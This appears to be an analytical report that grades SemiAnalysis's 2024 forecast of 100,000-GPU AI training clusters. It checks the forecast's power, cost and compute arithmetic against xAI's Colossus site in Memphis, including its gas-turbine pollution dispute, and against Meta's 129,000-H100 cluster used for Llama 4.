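# The 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast of 100,000-H100 training clusters, and how it turned out

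## What the June 2024 report claimed, and whether its arithmetic holds

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are groups of graphics processors (GPUs) with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. On 17 June 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis published Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball's *100,000 H100 Clusters*, which reported that several AI developers were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. That was about five times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts.

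There are three separate questions about these clusters: whether the developers built them, when they did, and whether any single training run used a whole cluster. The third question already mattered in 2024. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs inside a cluster of 24,000.

### The firm and the field in mid-2024

SemiAnalysis is an independent firm that covers the chip and AI supply chain. It publishes a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers, sells data models to institutions, and does consulting. Patel started it alone in 2020. According to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*, its customers include AI companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and investors, so it sells to some of the companies whose plans it reports. That presumably helps its access, but it also gives the firm a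 commercial interest in a large build-out.

The June report drew on a database of over 3,500 North American data centres, with satellite images to follow construction at individual sites, which *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) had described in March. Much of the report was therefore an account of building work already under way, which makes its forecast less daring than it may look today but easier to check.

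The usual measure of a training run's size is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. Patel and Nishball put GPT-4 at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from a run of 90 to 100 days on roughly 20,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor. OpenAI has not published these numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP but labels the figure low-precision. Epoch's estimate is also based on hardware and training time, so the two may agree because they share inputs.

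Patel and Nishball argued that AI capabilities had stagnated since GPT-4 because nobody had greatly increased the compute used to train a single model. Their claim about compute holds up. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all within a factor of 2.5 of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database page from the same period, listed no model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

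### Why one run needs its GPUs close together

*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes how developers train large language models synchronously. They split the training data into small batches and give each batch to a separate copy of the model on its own group of GPUs. Each copy calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust every parameter. The copies then average their gradients, apply the same update and start the next step together, so every copy has to wait for the slowest one to finish.

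There is also heavy traffic within each copy, because a large model does not fit on one chip. Patel and Nishball estimate that GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, with the extra data that training needs, take up as much as 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would fill at least 135 of them. Engineers deal with this by dividing the work in several ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across the eight GPUs of one server, which exchange results several times per layer.
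- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different servers, and each server passes its output to the next.
- Data parallelism is the use of many copies described above. It needs the least communication, so it can run over the slower links between groups of servers.

A signal in optical fibre takes 43.2 milliseconds to travel between the US east and west coasts and back, not counting delays from equipment. Over shorter distances, the problem is mostly cost. The cheaper optical transceivers reach about 50 metres. Those that reach from 500 metres to 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and beyond that the price is ten times higher or more. NVIDIA's (2023) design guide for H100 systems limits the cables from servers to their first switch to 50 metres and recommends 30.

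The network can use either InfiniBand, which NVIDIA sells, or Ethernet, for which NVIDIA sells Spectrum-X and Broadcom sells a competing switch chip, the Tomahawk 5. The number of ports on each switch limits how many GPUs the network can connect. Three layers of switches with *k* ports each can connect *k*³/4 GPUs at full speed. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switch of the time had 64 ports, which gives 65,536 GPUs, the same limit that Patel and Nishball state. The Ethernet switches had 128 ports, enough for over 500,000 GPUs. An InfiniBand cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needed a fourth layer and a third more transceivers, unless its builder accepted slower links between parts of it.

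Working in lockstep also makes a run fragile. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, says that one slow GPU can hold up thousands of others and that one failed GPU may force the whole job to restart. A restart begins from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model in training. In Patel and Nishball's example, a checkpoint is saved every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds. A failure just before the next save wastes 99 steps on 100,000 GPUs, or 229 GPU-days. That sum is right, but it amounts to only a little over three minutes of the cluster's time. The restart itself can take longer. *TrainMover* gives an average of about six and a half minutes for jobs on 8,192 GPUs. Copying the lost data from the memory of healthy GPUs, instead of loading a checkpoint, cuts the waste to a single step plus about 1.6 seconds of copying. Patel and Nishball write that most leading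 labs had adopted this method.

A single site was still not strictly necessary. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, and Patel and colleagues reported in September 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all carrying out plans to spread training over multiple campuses. One way is to synchronize often within a campus and less often between distant ones. In 2024 there were strong economic reasons to keep the chips close together, but the June report uses "cluster" loosely enough to allow some distance between them. No single building then had room for a new deployment of about 150 megawatts (MW), so a "100k cluster" generally meant a campus with several data-centre buildings on one site.

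### What the forecast said, and what it left open

In the central sentence of their public text, Patel and Nishball describe a race among AI labs to build clusters of over 100,000 GPUs. They name OpenAI (with Microsoft), xAI and Meta, and make clear that other labs are competing too. The sentence doesn't include when any of the three will finish, or in what order. It also refers to GPUs, while the title refers to H100s, so a cluster of newer chips would fit the description.

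Patel and Nishball give a date for only one cluster in their public text. They write that a 100,000-H100 cluster with a Spectrum-X network was being deployed and "will be operational by end of the year" (2024). They do not name its owner. Elsewhere they mention that xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee, the later site of its Colossus cluster, but they do not link the factory to the Spectrum-X cluster.

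In its broadest claim, SemiAnalysis said it was tracking over 15 data-centre projects, by companies including Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, ByteDance, xAI and Oracle, that would each have room for about 155 MW of AI servers and networking. This claim also has no date. It is weaker than a prediction of 15 clusters, because a company can fill such a building with machines that serve users, or with several smaller clusters.

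The public text never calls 100,000 GPUs the coming standard for frontier models. That interpretation came later, and although it is fairly natural given the number of companies on the list, a grade of the forecast should not depend on it. The final part of the report, which is behind a paywall, compares the parts and costs of four network designs and gives a floor plan.

Eleven weeks later, on 4 September 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the leading training clusters "have scaled to 100,000 GPUs this year", with clusters of 300,000 and more "in the works for 2025". The first claim covers more than one cluster but doesn't name any, and it leaves unclear whether the GPUs were only installed or already working together on one training run. The second claim is weaker than it may first seem, because a cluster could be in the works for 2025 and finished later.

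### Power, energy and cost

Data-centre operators measure size by critical IT power, the most electricity that the servers, network and storage can draw, without cooling and other building loads. Patel and Nishball put it at about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, five times the 30 MW of El Capitan, a US national laboratory's supercomputer. Their ingredients are 700 watts for each GPU, 575 watts for its share of the rest of the server, and about 10% on top for storage, switches and other equipment:

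(700 W + 575 W) × 1.10 × 100,000 ≈ 140 MW

The report's inputs are sound. NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, at no more than 10.2 kilowatts, which is exactly 1,275 watts per GPU. NVIDIA's design guide attributes about 90% of a full system's heat to the servers, which is consistent with the 10% addition. SemiAnalysis's own method from March 2024 gives 1,389 watts per GPU, or 139 MW for 100,000 GPUs.

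The sum is about 7% below the stated 150 MW and 10% below the 155 MW given later in the text. Patel and Nishball do not explain the difference. The last 5 MW may come from Spectrum-X, which they say needs network cards that use more power, adding 5 MW at this scale, but they do not make that link themselves. The rest may be rounding or a margin for spare machines. The gap is small for the purpose of grading the forecast.

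The report puts annual energy use at 1.59 terawatt-hours, which averages about 181 MW over the 8,760 hours in a year. The IT equipment draws at most 150 MW, so the figure must include cooling and other building overhead. The standard measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power entering a data centre divided by the power that reaches the IT equipment. If the equipment runs at full load all year, the report's figure implies a PUE of about 1.21.

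In March, Patel and colleagues had also used a PUE of 1.25 but assumed that equipment draws only 80% of its maximum on average. The two factors cancel, so equipment with the same 150 MW maximum would draw an average of 150 MW from the grid and use 1.31 terawatt-hours a year. NVIDIA's guide supports the higher June assumption, since it describes H100 servers as running at or near their peak continuously under AI workloads. A later SemiAnalysis guide to data-centre power says only that AI training draws more than 80%. The June figure looks like the upper end of a range that starts near 1.3 terawatt-hours. Any comparison of the forecast with a site's grid connection also has to include overhead, which raises the requirement to around 180 MW.

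At the report's rate of $0.078 per kilowatt-hour, 1.59 terawatt-hours costs $124 million, which matches the stated $123.9 million. The "standard rate" is an industrial one. The US Energy Information Administration's *Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers by End-Use Sector* lists average 2023 prices of 8.04 cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial customers and 12.59 cents for commercial customers. At the commercial price, the bill would be about $200 million.

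Either amount is small compared with the cost of the servers, which Patel and Nishball put at more than $4 billion, or $40,000 per GPU, excluding buildings. A year's electricity at the industrial rate costs about 3% of that. So when they call power a limit on these clusters, the problem is mainly getting enough of it in one place soon enough, rather than its price.

### Compute and the 6 × 10²⁶ yardstick

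The report puts the peak speed of 100,000 H100s at 198 exaFLOP per second in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, and 99 in 16-bit formats such as BF16 (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second per chip in FP8 and 1,979 trillion in BF16. Those speeds assume sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic, and NVIDIA's datasheet notes that the chip is half as fast without it. Halving the advertised speeds and multiplying by 100,000 gives the report's figures.

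No training run reaches the peak. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a cluster's peak speed that goes into training the model. Patel and Nishball write that labs were achieving up to 35% in FP8 and 40% in 16-bit formats on very large models. For a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this gives:

198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 28 times GPT-4's training compute. The same cluster would match GPT-4's training compute in 3.6 days, so the report's "four days" is also right.

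The report's claim of a 31.5-fold gain in peak speed over the GPT-4 cluster needs correcting, because it compares FP8 on the new cluster with BF16 on the old one. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in BF16, so the GPT-4 cluster's 20,000 A100s reach about 6.2 exaFLOP per second, close to the report's 6.28. Dividing the new cluster's 198 exaFLOP per second by 6.28 gives 31.5, but the 198 is an FP8 figure. In BF16 on both clusters, the gain is about 16-fold. Analysts compare clusters of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. In BF16, the GPT-4 cluster was equivalent to about 6,300 H100s, compared with 100,000 in the new cluster.

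The larger number is partly justified, because the A100 has no FP8 mode and a lab that trains in FP8 does gain from the new format. The gain is less than a factor of two, since MFU is lower in FP8, and a lab that stays with BF16 gains nothing. The Epoch AI analysis *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses 16-bit speeds for the new hardware to match GPT-4's training. At those speeds and 40% MFU, 100,000 H100s would perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

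Even the lower figure assumes that the cluster keeps running. Patel and Nishball note that unreliable hardware reduces MFU significantly. *TrainMover* cites a report from Meta in which jobs on 8,192 GPUs spent only 60% of their time on productive training. If the same were true of a run on 100,000 GPUs, and the 35% applied only to its productive hours, the FP8 total would drop to 3.6 × 10²⁶. The 6 × 10²⁶ figure is best read as an estimate of what a well-run cluster could do. Patel and Nishball did not predict that anyone would train a model with that much compute by a given date.

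### Gradable claims

The table restates the report's claims as tests. Some of the thresholds are judgement calls, especially for single runs, where the lower bound is the BF16 figure and "nearly all" allows for the spare machines operators keep to replace broken ones. Alibaba, for example, reserves 6% of its GPUs. The failure and network rows come from two other statements in the June text: that a new cluster would have its first job failure within about 26 minutes, and that large cloud companies would move away from InfiniBand.

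| Subject | Claim | What would count as met |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | OpenAI/Microsoft, xAI and Meta are racing to build clusters of over 100,000 GPUs (no date) | Each has more than 100,000 GPUs on one network, normally on one campus |
| Dated cluster | An unnamed Spectrum-X cluster of 100,000 H100s operates by the end of 2024 | A cluster of that size and type is running by 31 December 2024 |
| Wider trend (September 2024) | Leading clusters reached 100,000 GPUs in 2024; 300,000 and more in the works for 2025 | At least two clusters of 100,000 by the end of 2024; work on a cluster of 300,000 under way in 2025 |
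| Power | About 150 MW of critical IT power | 140 to 155 MW for 100,000 H100s, or up to about 180 MW with building overhead |
| Cost | Over $4 billion for servers alone | Server spending of $40,000 or more per H100 |
| Limiting factor | Power and data-centre space | Builders with money and chips still wait for electricity or buildings |
| Failure rate | First job failure after about 26 minutes on a new cluster | Large clusters log network failures at a similar rate, adjusted for size |
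| Network | Large cloud companies switch away from InfiniBand | Their new clusters of this size mostly use Ethernet |
| Single runs | 100 days on the whole cluster can yield 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | One run of 3.4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more, on nearly all of a cluster's GPUs |

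## xAI's Colossus: the cluster that came early, and the test of power as the limit

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in July 2023, was the youngest of the three builders that Patel and Nishball named, and the first to finish. Its cluster, Colossus, fills the old Memphis factory that their report had mentioned in passing, a former plant of the appliance maker Electrolux.

### From factory to 200,000 GPUs

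Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which tracks the site through satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024. On 2 September, Musk wrote on X that xAI had brought its "100k H100 training cluster online" that weekend, 122 days after starting (Fortune, 2024), which implies a start in early May. xAI writes in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it the project would take 24 months.

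NVIDIA (2024) repeated the 122-day figure in an October press release and added that training began 19 days after the first rack of servers arrived. The 19 days probably refer only to the first part of the cluster. Musk had already announced in July that the cluster was switched on. According to Data Center Dynamics, SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that xAI had about 32,000 GPUs and would bring the rest online by the fourth quarter.

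After Musk's September claim, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that he might be overstating how many GPUs were working as a single cluster, and that no other company had managed to connect 100,000. Later that month Semafor quoted this report and wrote, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that xAI had just had all 100,000 chips online at the same time. Epoch AI dates the 100,000 GPUs to 2 September, about three weeks earlier.

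xAI writes that it then doubled the cluster in 92 days. It also counts 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 GPUs in February 2025, which leaves about two months between the first phase and the second. Epoch AI lists 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a later version of the chip, as online by 17 February 2025. In July xAI added about 30,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which brought the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents. Two months later, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, still called it the largest single cluster in full operation, leaving aside Google's training across several sites.

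### The forecast's unnamed cluster

Colossus is very likely the unnamed Spectrum-X cluster that Patel and Nishball expected to be running by the end of 2024, though this is an inference. The size, network supplier and timing all match. NVIDIA's press release also describes three layers of SN5600 switches with BlueField-3 network cards, the same parts and number of layers that Patel and Nishball discuss for such a cluster. The matching parts are weaker evidence, since any buyer of Spectrum-X at this scale would probably have used them. The Information's remark that nobody else had connected 100,000 GPUs by September is more useful, because it leaves few other candidates.

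If the identification is right, the forecast's only dated claim came true three to four months early. xAI also beat the estimate SemiAnalysis gave in July. The forecast cost of more than $4 billion for the servers alone looks about right too, as it is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of $5.3 billion in capital costs at the 100,000-GPU stage.

### Where the electricity came from

When Colossus started up in July 2024, it had about 8 MW of grid power. Patel at first argued on X that xAI could not be running the cluster, because the site was drawing only enough grid power for about 4,000 GPUs. He changed his mind after finding 14 truck-mounted gas generators in satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* reports his calculation that the generators, at 2.5 MW each, added 35 MW, and that the total of 43 MW was enough for about 32,000 GPUs if xAI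 limited the GPUs' power somewhat.

Over the summer the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), upgraded the existing substation to 50 MW. In early November its supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), approved 150 MW, Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*. But the first 150 MW was still not online on 7 January, according to Mathews (2025) in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty...*. MLGW had to schedule construction of a new substation, which xAI paid for.

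The new substation was in service by 9 May, according to BigDATAwire's *Colossus AI Hits 200,000 GPUs as Musk Ramps Up AI Ambitions* (2025). A second 150 MW required another substation. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* says xAI agreed to let the utility reduce its supply when the grid is under stress. Cleanview's site profile, *Colossus 1 & 2*, concludes from satellite images that the second substation is also finished.

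The table compares the grid supply with the IT power that the GPUs could draw. The IT figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for the July 2024 figure, which multiplies SemiAnalysis's GPU count by Epoch AI's rate of about 1,390 watts per GPU.

| Date | GPUs | IT power at full load | Grid supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | about 32,000 | 44 MW | 8 MW |
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 50 MW |
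| May 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 150 MW |
| Early 2026 | about 230,000 | 340 MW | 300 MW |

Even without counting cooling, the grid supply was below full load at every step, and xAI made up most of the difference with gas. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, count 34 truck-mounted generators in the first deployment, which would supply 85 MW at 2.5 MW each. With 50 MW from the grid, that makes 135 MW, close to the 139 MW that the first 100,000 GPUs needed. xAI also rented gas turbines of about 16 MW each, and three would have covered cooling. Pandey and colleagues overstate the case when they write that xAI "entirely bypassed the grid", since the grid could supply roughly a third of the power in September 2024.

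By May 2025 the site also had 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries. They serve as backup and cover short peaks in demand, but they only store electricity, so they could not make up a power shortfall that lasted for months.

Press reports that Colossus needed 155 MW do not confirm the forecast, because the number is almost certainly the figure from the June report. A Tom's Hardware writer attributed it to Patel in July 2024 and to "experts" in November. Epoch AI's estimate of 139 MW is not strong confirmation either. It doubles exactly, to 278 MW, when the number of GPUs doubles, so it looks like a power rating multiplied by a chip count.

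Better evidence comes from a May 2026 deal in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent the site. According to Epoch AI, the announced capacity was more than 300 MW, presumably of IT power, and over 220,000 GPUs. That is about 1,360 watts per GPU, or 136 MW for 100,000 GPUs, slightly below the forecast 140 to 155 MW. The comparison is rough because both announced numbers are minimums and the site by then included newer chips that draw more power.

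### The dispute over the gas turbines

xAI's generators allowed it to start early, but they also set off a long dispute over air pollution. Cleanview reports that the Memphis site had a permit for 15 turbines, while aerial photographs revealed 35 at the peak. Epoch AI dates the permit to July 2025, about a year after the first generators arrived. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal advocacy group, appealed against it.

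Opposition was strongest in the predominantly Black neighbourhoods nearby. KeShaun Pearson, who directs Memphis Community Against Pollution, accused xAI of exploiting loopholes that let it pollute the air. Amanda Garcia, an SELC attorney, said TVA's board had "rubberstamped" the request for grid power without studying its effect on local people. Doug McGowan, MLGW's chief executive, told the city council that xAI's demand would not strain the grid or make supply less reliable for other customers. xAI treated the generators as temporary and removed many once the substations were working. Cleanview counted 12 turbines in satellite images from May 2026.

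The main legal fight is now across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines power Colossus 2, xAI's later and larger site. The dispute is over whether turbines on trailers need permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts them for up to a year because it considers them mobile. SELC argues that they are stationary under federal law because they cannot move under their own power.

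In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued with SELC and Earthjustice, and in May it asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The site allegedly emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

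The federal government has taken xAI's side. Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in October, asking the court to declare that the department can end the lawsuit. The case is still going ahead. Stan (2026) reported on 1 November in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that a judge had rejected xAI's motion to dismiss it.

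If the courts decide that mobile turbines need a permit from the start, anyone who wants to repeat what xAI did in Memphis could lose much of the time that xAI saved. Pandey and colleagues write that an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more, even in states that grant them quickly.

### Was power the limit?

Patel and Nishball wrote that a lack of power and data-centre space would hold these clusters back. In Memphis, the first 150 MW of grid power arrived between January and May 2025, four to eight months after the GPUs were running. If xAI had waited for that power, the forecast's only dated claim would have been wrong.

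xAI lacked a large enough grid connection, but it did not wait for one. It could get electricity by buying gas and renting generators to burn it, and the start slipped little, if at all. The lack of grid power affected where and how xAI built Colossus much more than when.

Pandey and colleagues say that on-site power is often much more expensive than grid power, but this matters less to an AI developer than to most industries. At the June report's prices, a year's electricity for 100,000 H100s costs $124 million, so even tripling the price adds only about $250 million. Pandey and colleagues put an AI cloud's revenue at $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, or $1.5 to $1.8 billion for 150 MW. xAI was not renting out Colossus in 2024, but the comparison gives an idea of what leaving the chips idle for eight months would have cost.

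Colossus was also unusual because every other major cluster in operation at the end of 2025 ran on grid power, according to Pandey and colleagues. They write that the large data centres opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their supply in 2022 and 2023, before the June report came out. The power limit was hardest on companies that started late, as xAI did, or that wanted to grow faster than planned.

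Microsoft seems to have been in the second position by November 2025. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was power and building data centres fast enough near it. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025) quotes him as saying that he might have chips in inventory "that I can't plug in", and that "in fact, that is my problem today". Patel and Nishball had described a similar problem, including the shortage of buildings. Nadella had some reason to stress scarcity, because he was answering a question about whether there would soon be too much computing capacity, as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* notes. But the admission is awkward for a chief executive, which makes it more credible.

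In 2026 chips were scarce again as well. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines as bottlenecks, along with memory and advanced packaging, the manufacturing stage that joins processors and memory into one unit. Asianet Newsable (November 2026), in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, reports much the same combination from the agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*. So power is a binding limit for some builders, but it is hard to argue that it is the only one for the industry as a whole.

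The difference between a shortage of grid connections and a shortage of electricity has also become less clear. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate that spare capacity on the US grid is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. They calculate that the country adds only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, so faster connections alone would not solve the problem. Large gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

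Even so, they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028, partly because smaller engines and fuel cells are quicker to obtain. The forecast depends on permits as well as equipment, and it comes from an energy model that SemiAnalysis sells. If it is right, on-site generation, which xAI used as an emergency measure in 2024, will become the normal way to power new US data centres.

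### What xAI trained there, and who uses it now

xAI used Colossus to train Grok 3, which it released on 17 February 2025, and Grok 4, which followed in July. Epoch AI's database of models puts Grok 3 at roughly 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶. Both estimates are below the 6 × 10²⁶ that Patel and Nishball calculated for 100 days of training in FP8, but above the 3.4 × 10²⁶ that the same cluster would reach in BF16.

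xAI had enough time for a run of that size, but not much more. At the BF16 rate, the cluster could have performed 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 145 days from late September 2024 to the release of Grok 3 if it ran without interruption. To reach the upper end of the estimate, xAI would probably have needed FP8 or some of the second 100,000 GPUs.

It is less certain that a single run used the whole cluster. According to Epoch AI, xAI said on the day of Grok 3's release that it was "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs". The site had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, so one job may have used all of the H100s. The figure is xAI's own, and the company did not link it to Grok 3, but it is the best evidence that a single job at Colossus used more than 100,000 GPUs.

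In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. By then, xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Cleanview, which cites SpaceX's stock-market filing, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a reduced fee in the first two months. At the full rate, the payments would exceed Epoch AI's $12.9 billion estimate of Colossus 1's capital cost in less than a year, although they also cover capacity at Colossus 2. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

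## Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s: built as forecast, but how much did one run use?

Meta passed 100,000 H100s within weeks of xAI. It took the space and power from data centres it was already running, without building a new site or bringing in a fleet of generators.

### From one building to five

In late 2023 Meta built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, then among the largest in the world. Its engineers designed each cluster to use all the power in one data-centre building, typically "low 10s of megawatts", according to Meta's history of its infrastructure. That fits the June report's inputs, which come to about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, or 34 MW for a cluster of this size. When Meta announced the clusters in March 2024, it aimed to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

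A single building had little room for more GPUs. Five days before the June report, Meta (2024) wrote that nobody can change a data centre's power and cooling quickly. Its engineers had already moved supporting services out of the data halls to fit as many GPU racks as possible.

To build a larger cluster, Meta had to join several buildings. Its sites usually have five or more identical buildings, and it emptied five that were in use to make a single cluster of 129,000 H100s, "all in a matter of months". Yee Jiun Song, who runs infrastructure engineering at Meta, called taking down working data centres "extremely expensive". *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Meta had to move thousands of racks without causing outages that its users would notice.

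Rohit Puri, a Meta network engineer, spoke about the network at the company's @Scale conference in August 2025. ZenML's summary of Meta's presentation, *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), describes 38 "AI zones" of 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs each. Four buildings have eight zones each, and the fifth has six zones plus a hall for storage and other support. Two GPUs can be up to 3 kilometres apart.

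A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on the software that moves data between GPUs. Meta also gave the links between zones 2.8 times less capacity than full-speed connections would need. The ratio was seven in its earlier Llama 3 cluster, whose design Patel and Nishball had used as their example of how builders save on network costs.

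All of this supports SemiAnalysis's point that a "100k cluster" generally means a campus. At the June report's figure of 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 129,000 H100s need about 180 MW, or 36 MW in each of the five buildings. Bland's *AI Infra at Meta*, a set of conference slides, also cites power constraints as the reason Meta often has to spread its GPUs over large distances.

### When the cluster was ready

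At the end of October 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training its Llama 4 models "on a cluster that is bigger than 100,000 H100s". He added that it was bigger than anything he had seen reported for other companies, according to TweakTown's *Meta using over 100,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs for Llama 4*. His comparison is plausible, since Colossus had 100,000 GPUs at the time.

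The trade publication Converge Digest dates the 129,000-GPU cluster to 2023, which is almost certainly a mistake. In Meta's own account, the two 24,000-GPU clusters came late that year and the large one followed. Meta (2025) also writes that it went from 4,000 to 24,000 to 129,000 GPUs in less than two years. That is consistent with 2024, but Meta does not give a month.

The Information reported in September 2024 that nobody except xAI had managed to connect 100,000 GPUs. If that was right, Meta's cluster reached that size in September or October. But Patel and colleagues had written on 4 September that leading clusters, in the plural, had already reached it, so Meta may have installed the GPUs a little earlier. Either way, Meta passed 100,000 less than five months after the forecast, though the rest of the 129,000 may have come online later.

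### Did one run use the whole cluster?

Zuckerberg's statement doesn't show how much of the cluster one run used, because he was talking about several models and a large cluster can train more than one at a time. Later evidence points to two different numbers.

The smaller number comes from *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta's April 2025 announcement of the models. Meta released two of them, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth, which was still in training. It trained Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the cluster, at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU.

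The larger number comes from Meta's engineers. According to the abstract of a Meta talk on @Scale, Llama 4's pre-training, the long first stage of training, used "100K GPUs", six times as many as its predecessor. ZenML reconciles the two figures by reporting that training began on 32,000 GPUs and later grew to about 100,000 "in the same workload". This is the most direct evidence of a run that size at Meta, but it is a second-hand summary of a talk.

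Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) write in another Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, that models after Llama 3 raised the size of training to between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs. This adds little independent evidence, because one of the three references they give is the June 2024 SemiAnalysis report itself and another is the Llama 4 announcement, which mentions only 32,000 GPUs.

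Their failure log covers a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs, for a model with two trillion parameters divided among "experts". Behemoth closely fits that description. The log lists 678 interruptions, at a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 74 days of training. If the job was Behemoth, Meta did a large part of the training on a quarter of its cluster.

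The largest Meta job with published measurements was a test in which Salpekar and colleagues trained a model on 98,304 H100s in four buildings, about 76% of the 129,000. They could do this only once and briefly, and they plan to repeat it when 100,000 GPUs are available for training again.

Meta most likely used about 100,000 GPUs in a single job for part of Llama 4's pre-training, and 32,000 for much of the rest. There is no sign of a job on all 129,000 GPUs.

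### How much compute went into Behemoth

The number of GPUs matters less for the total than it may seem, because the size of the model and the amount of data largely determine the training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of text that a model processes. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token: 288 billion out of nearly two trillion. Meta put the training data for Llama 4 at more than 30 trillion tokens. This gives:

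6 × 288 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 2.4 times GPT-4's training compute and less than a tenth of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Patel and Nishball calculated for 100 days on a full cluster. Behemoth would have needed almost 350 trillion tokens to reach their figure. The estimate for Behemoth is uncertain because the model was unfinished and Meta did not say how many of the tokens it had been trained on. The failure log allows a rough check. At 390 trillion operations per second each, 32,000 GPUs would perform just under 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 74 days, allowing for the few per cent of time lost to failures.

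These totals also limit how long Meta could have used 100,000 GPUs for the model. At the published speed, 32,000 GPUs would take 48 days to perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100,000 would take 15 days.

Behemoth's training speed was below the forecast. An H100's peak in FP8 is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so Behemoth's MFU was about 20%, while Patel and Nishball had assumed 35%. At Behemoth's speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. This equals the BF16 estimate, so in this run Meta got none of the extra compute that the forecast expected from FP8.

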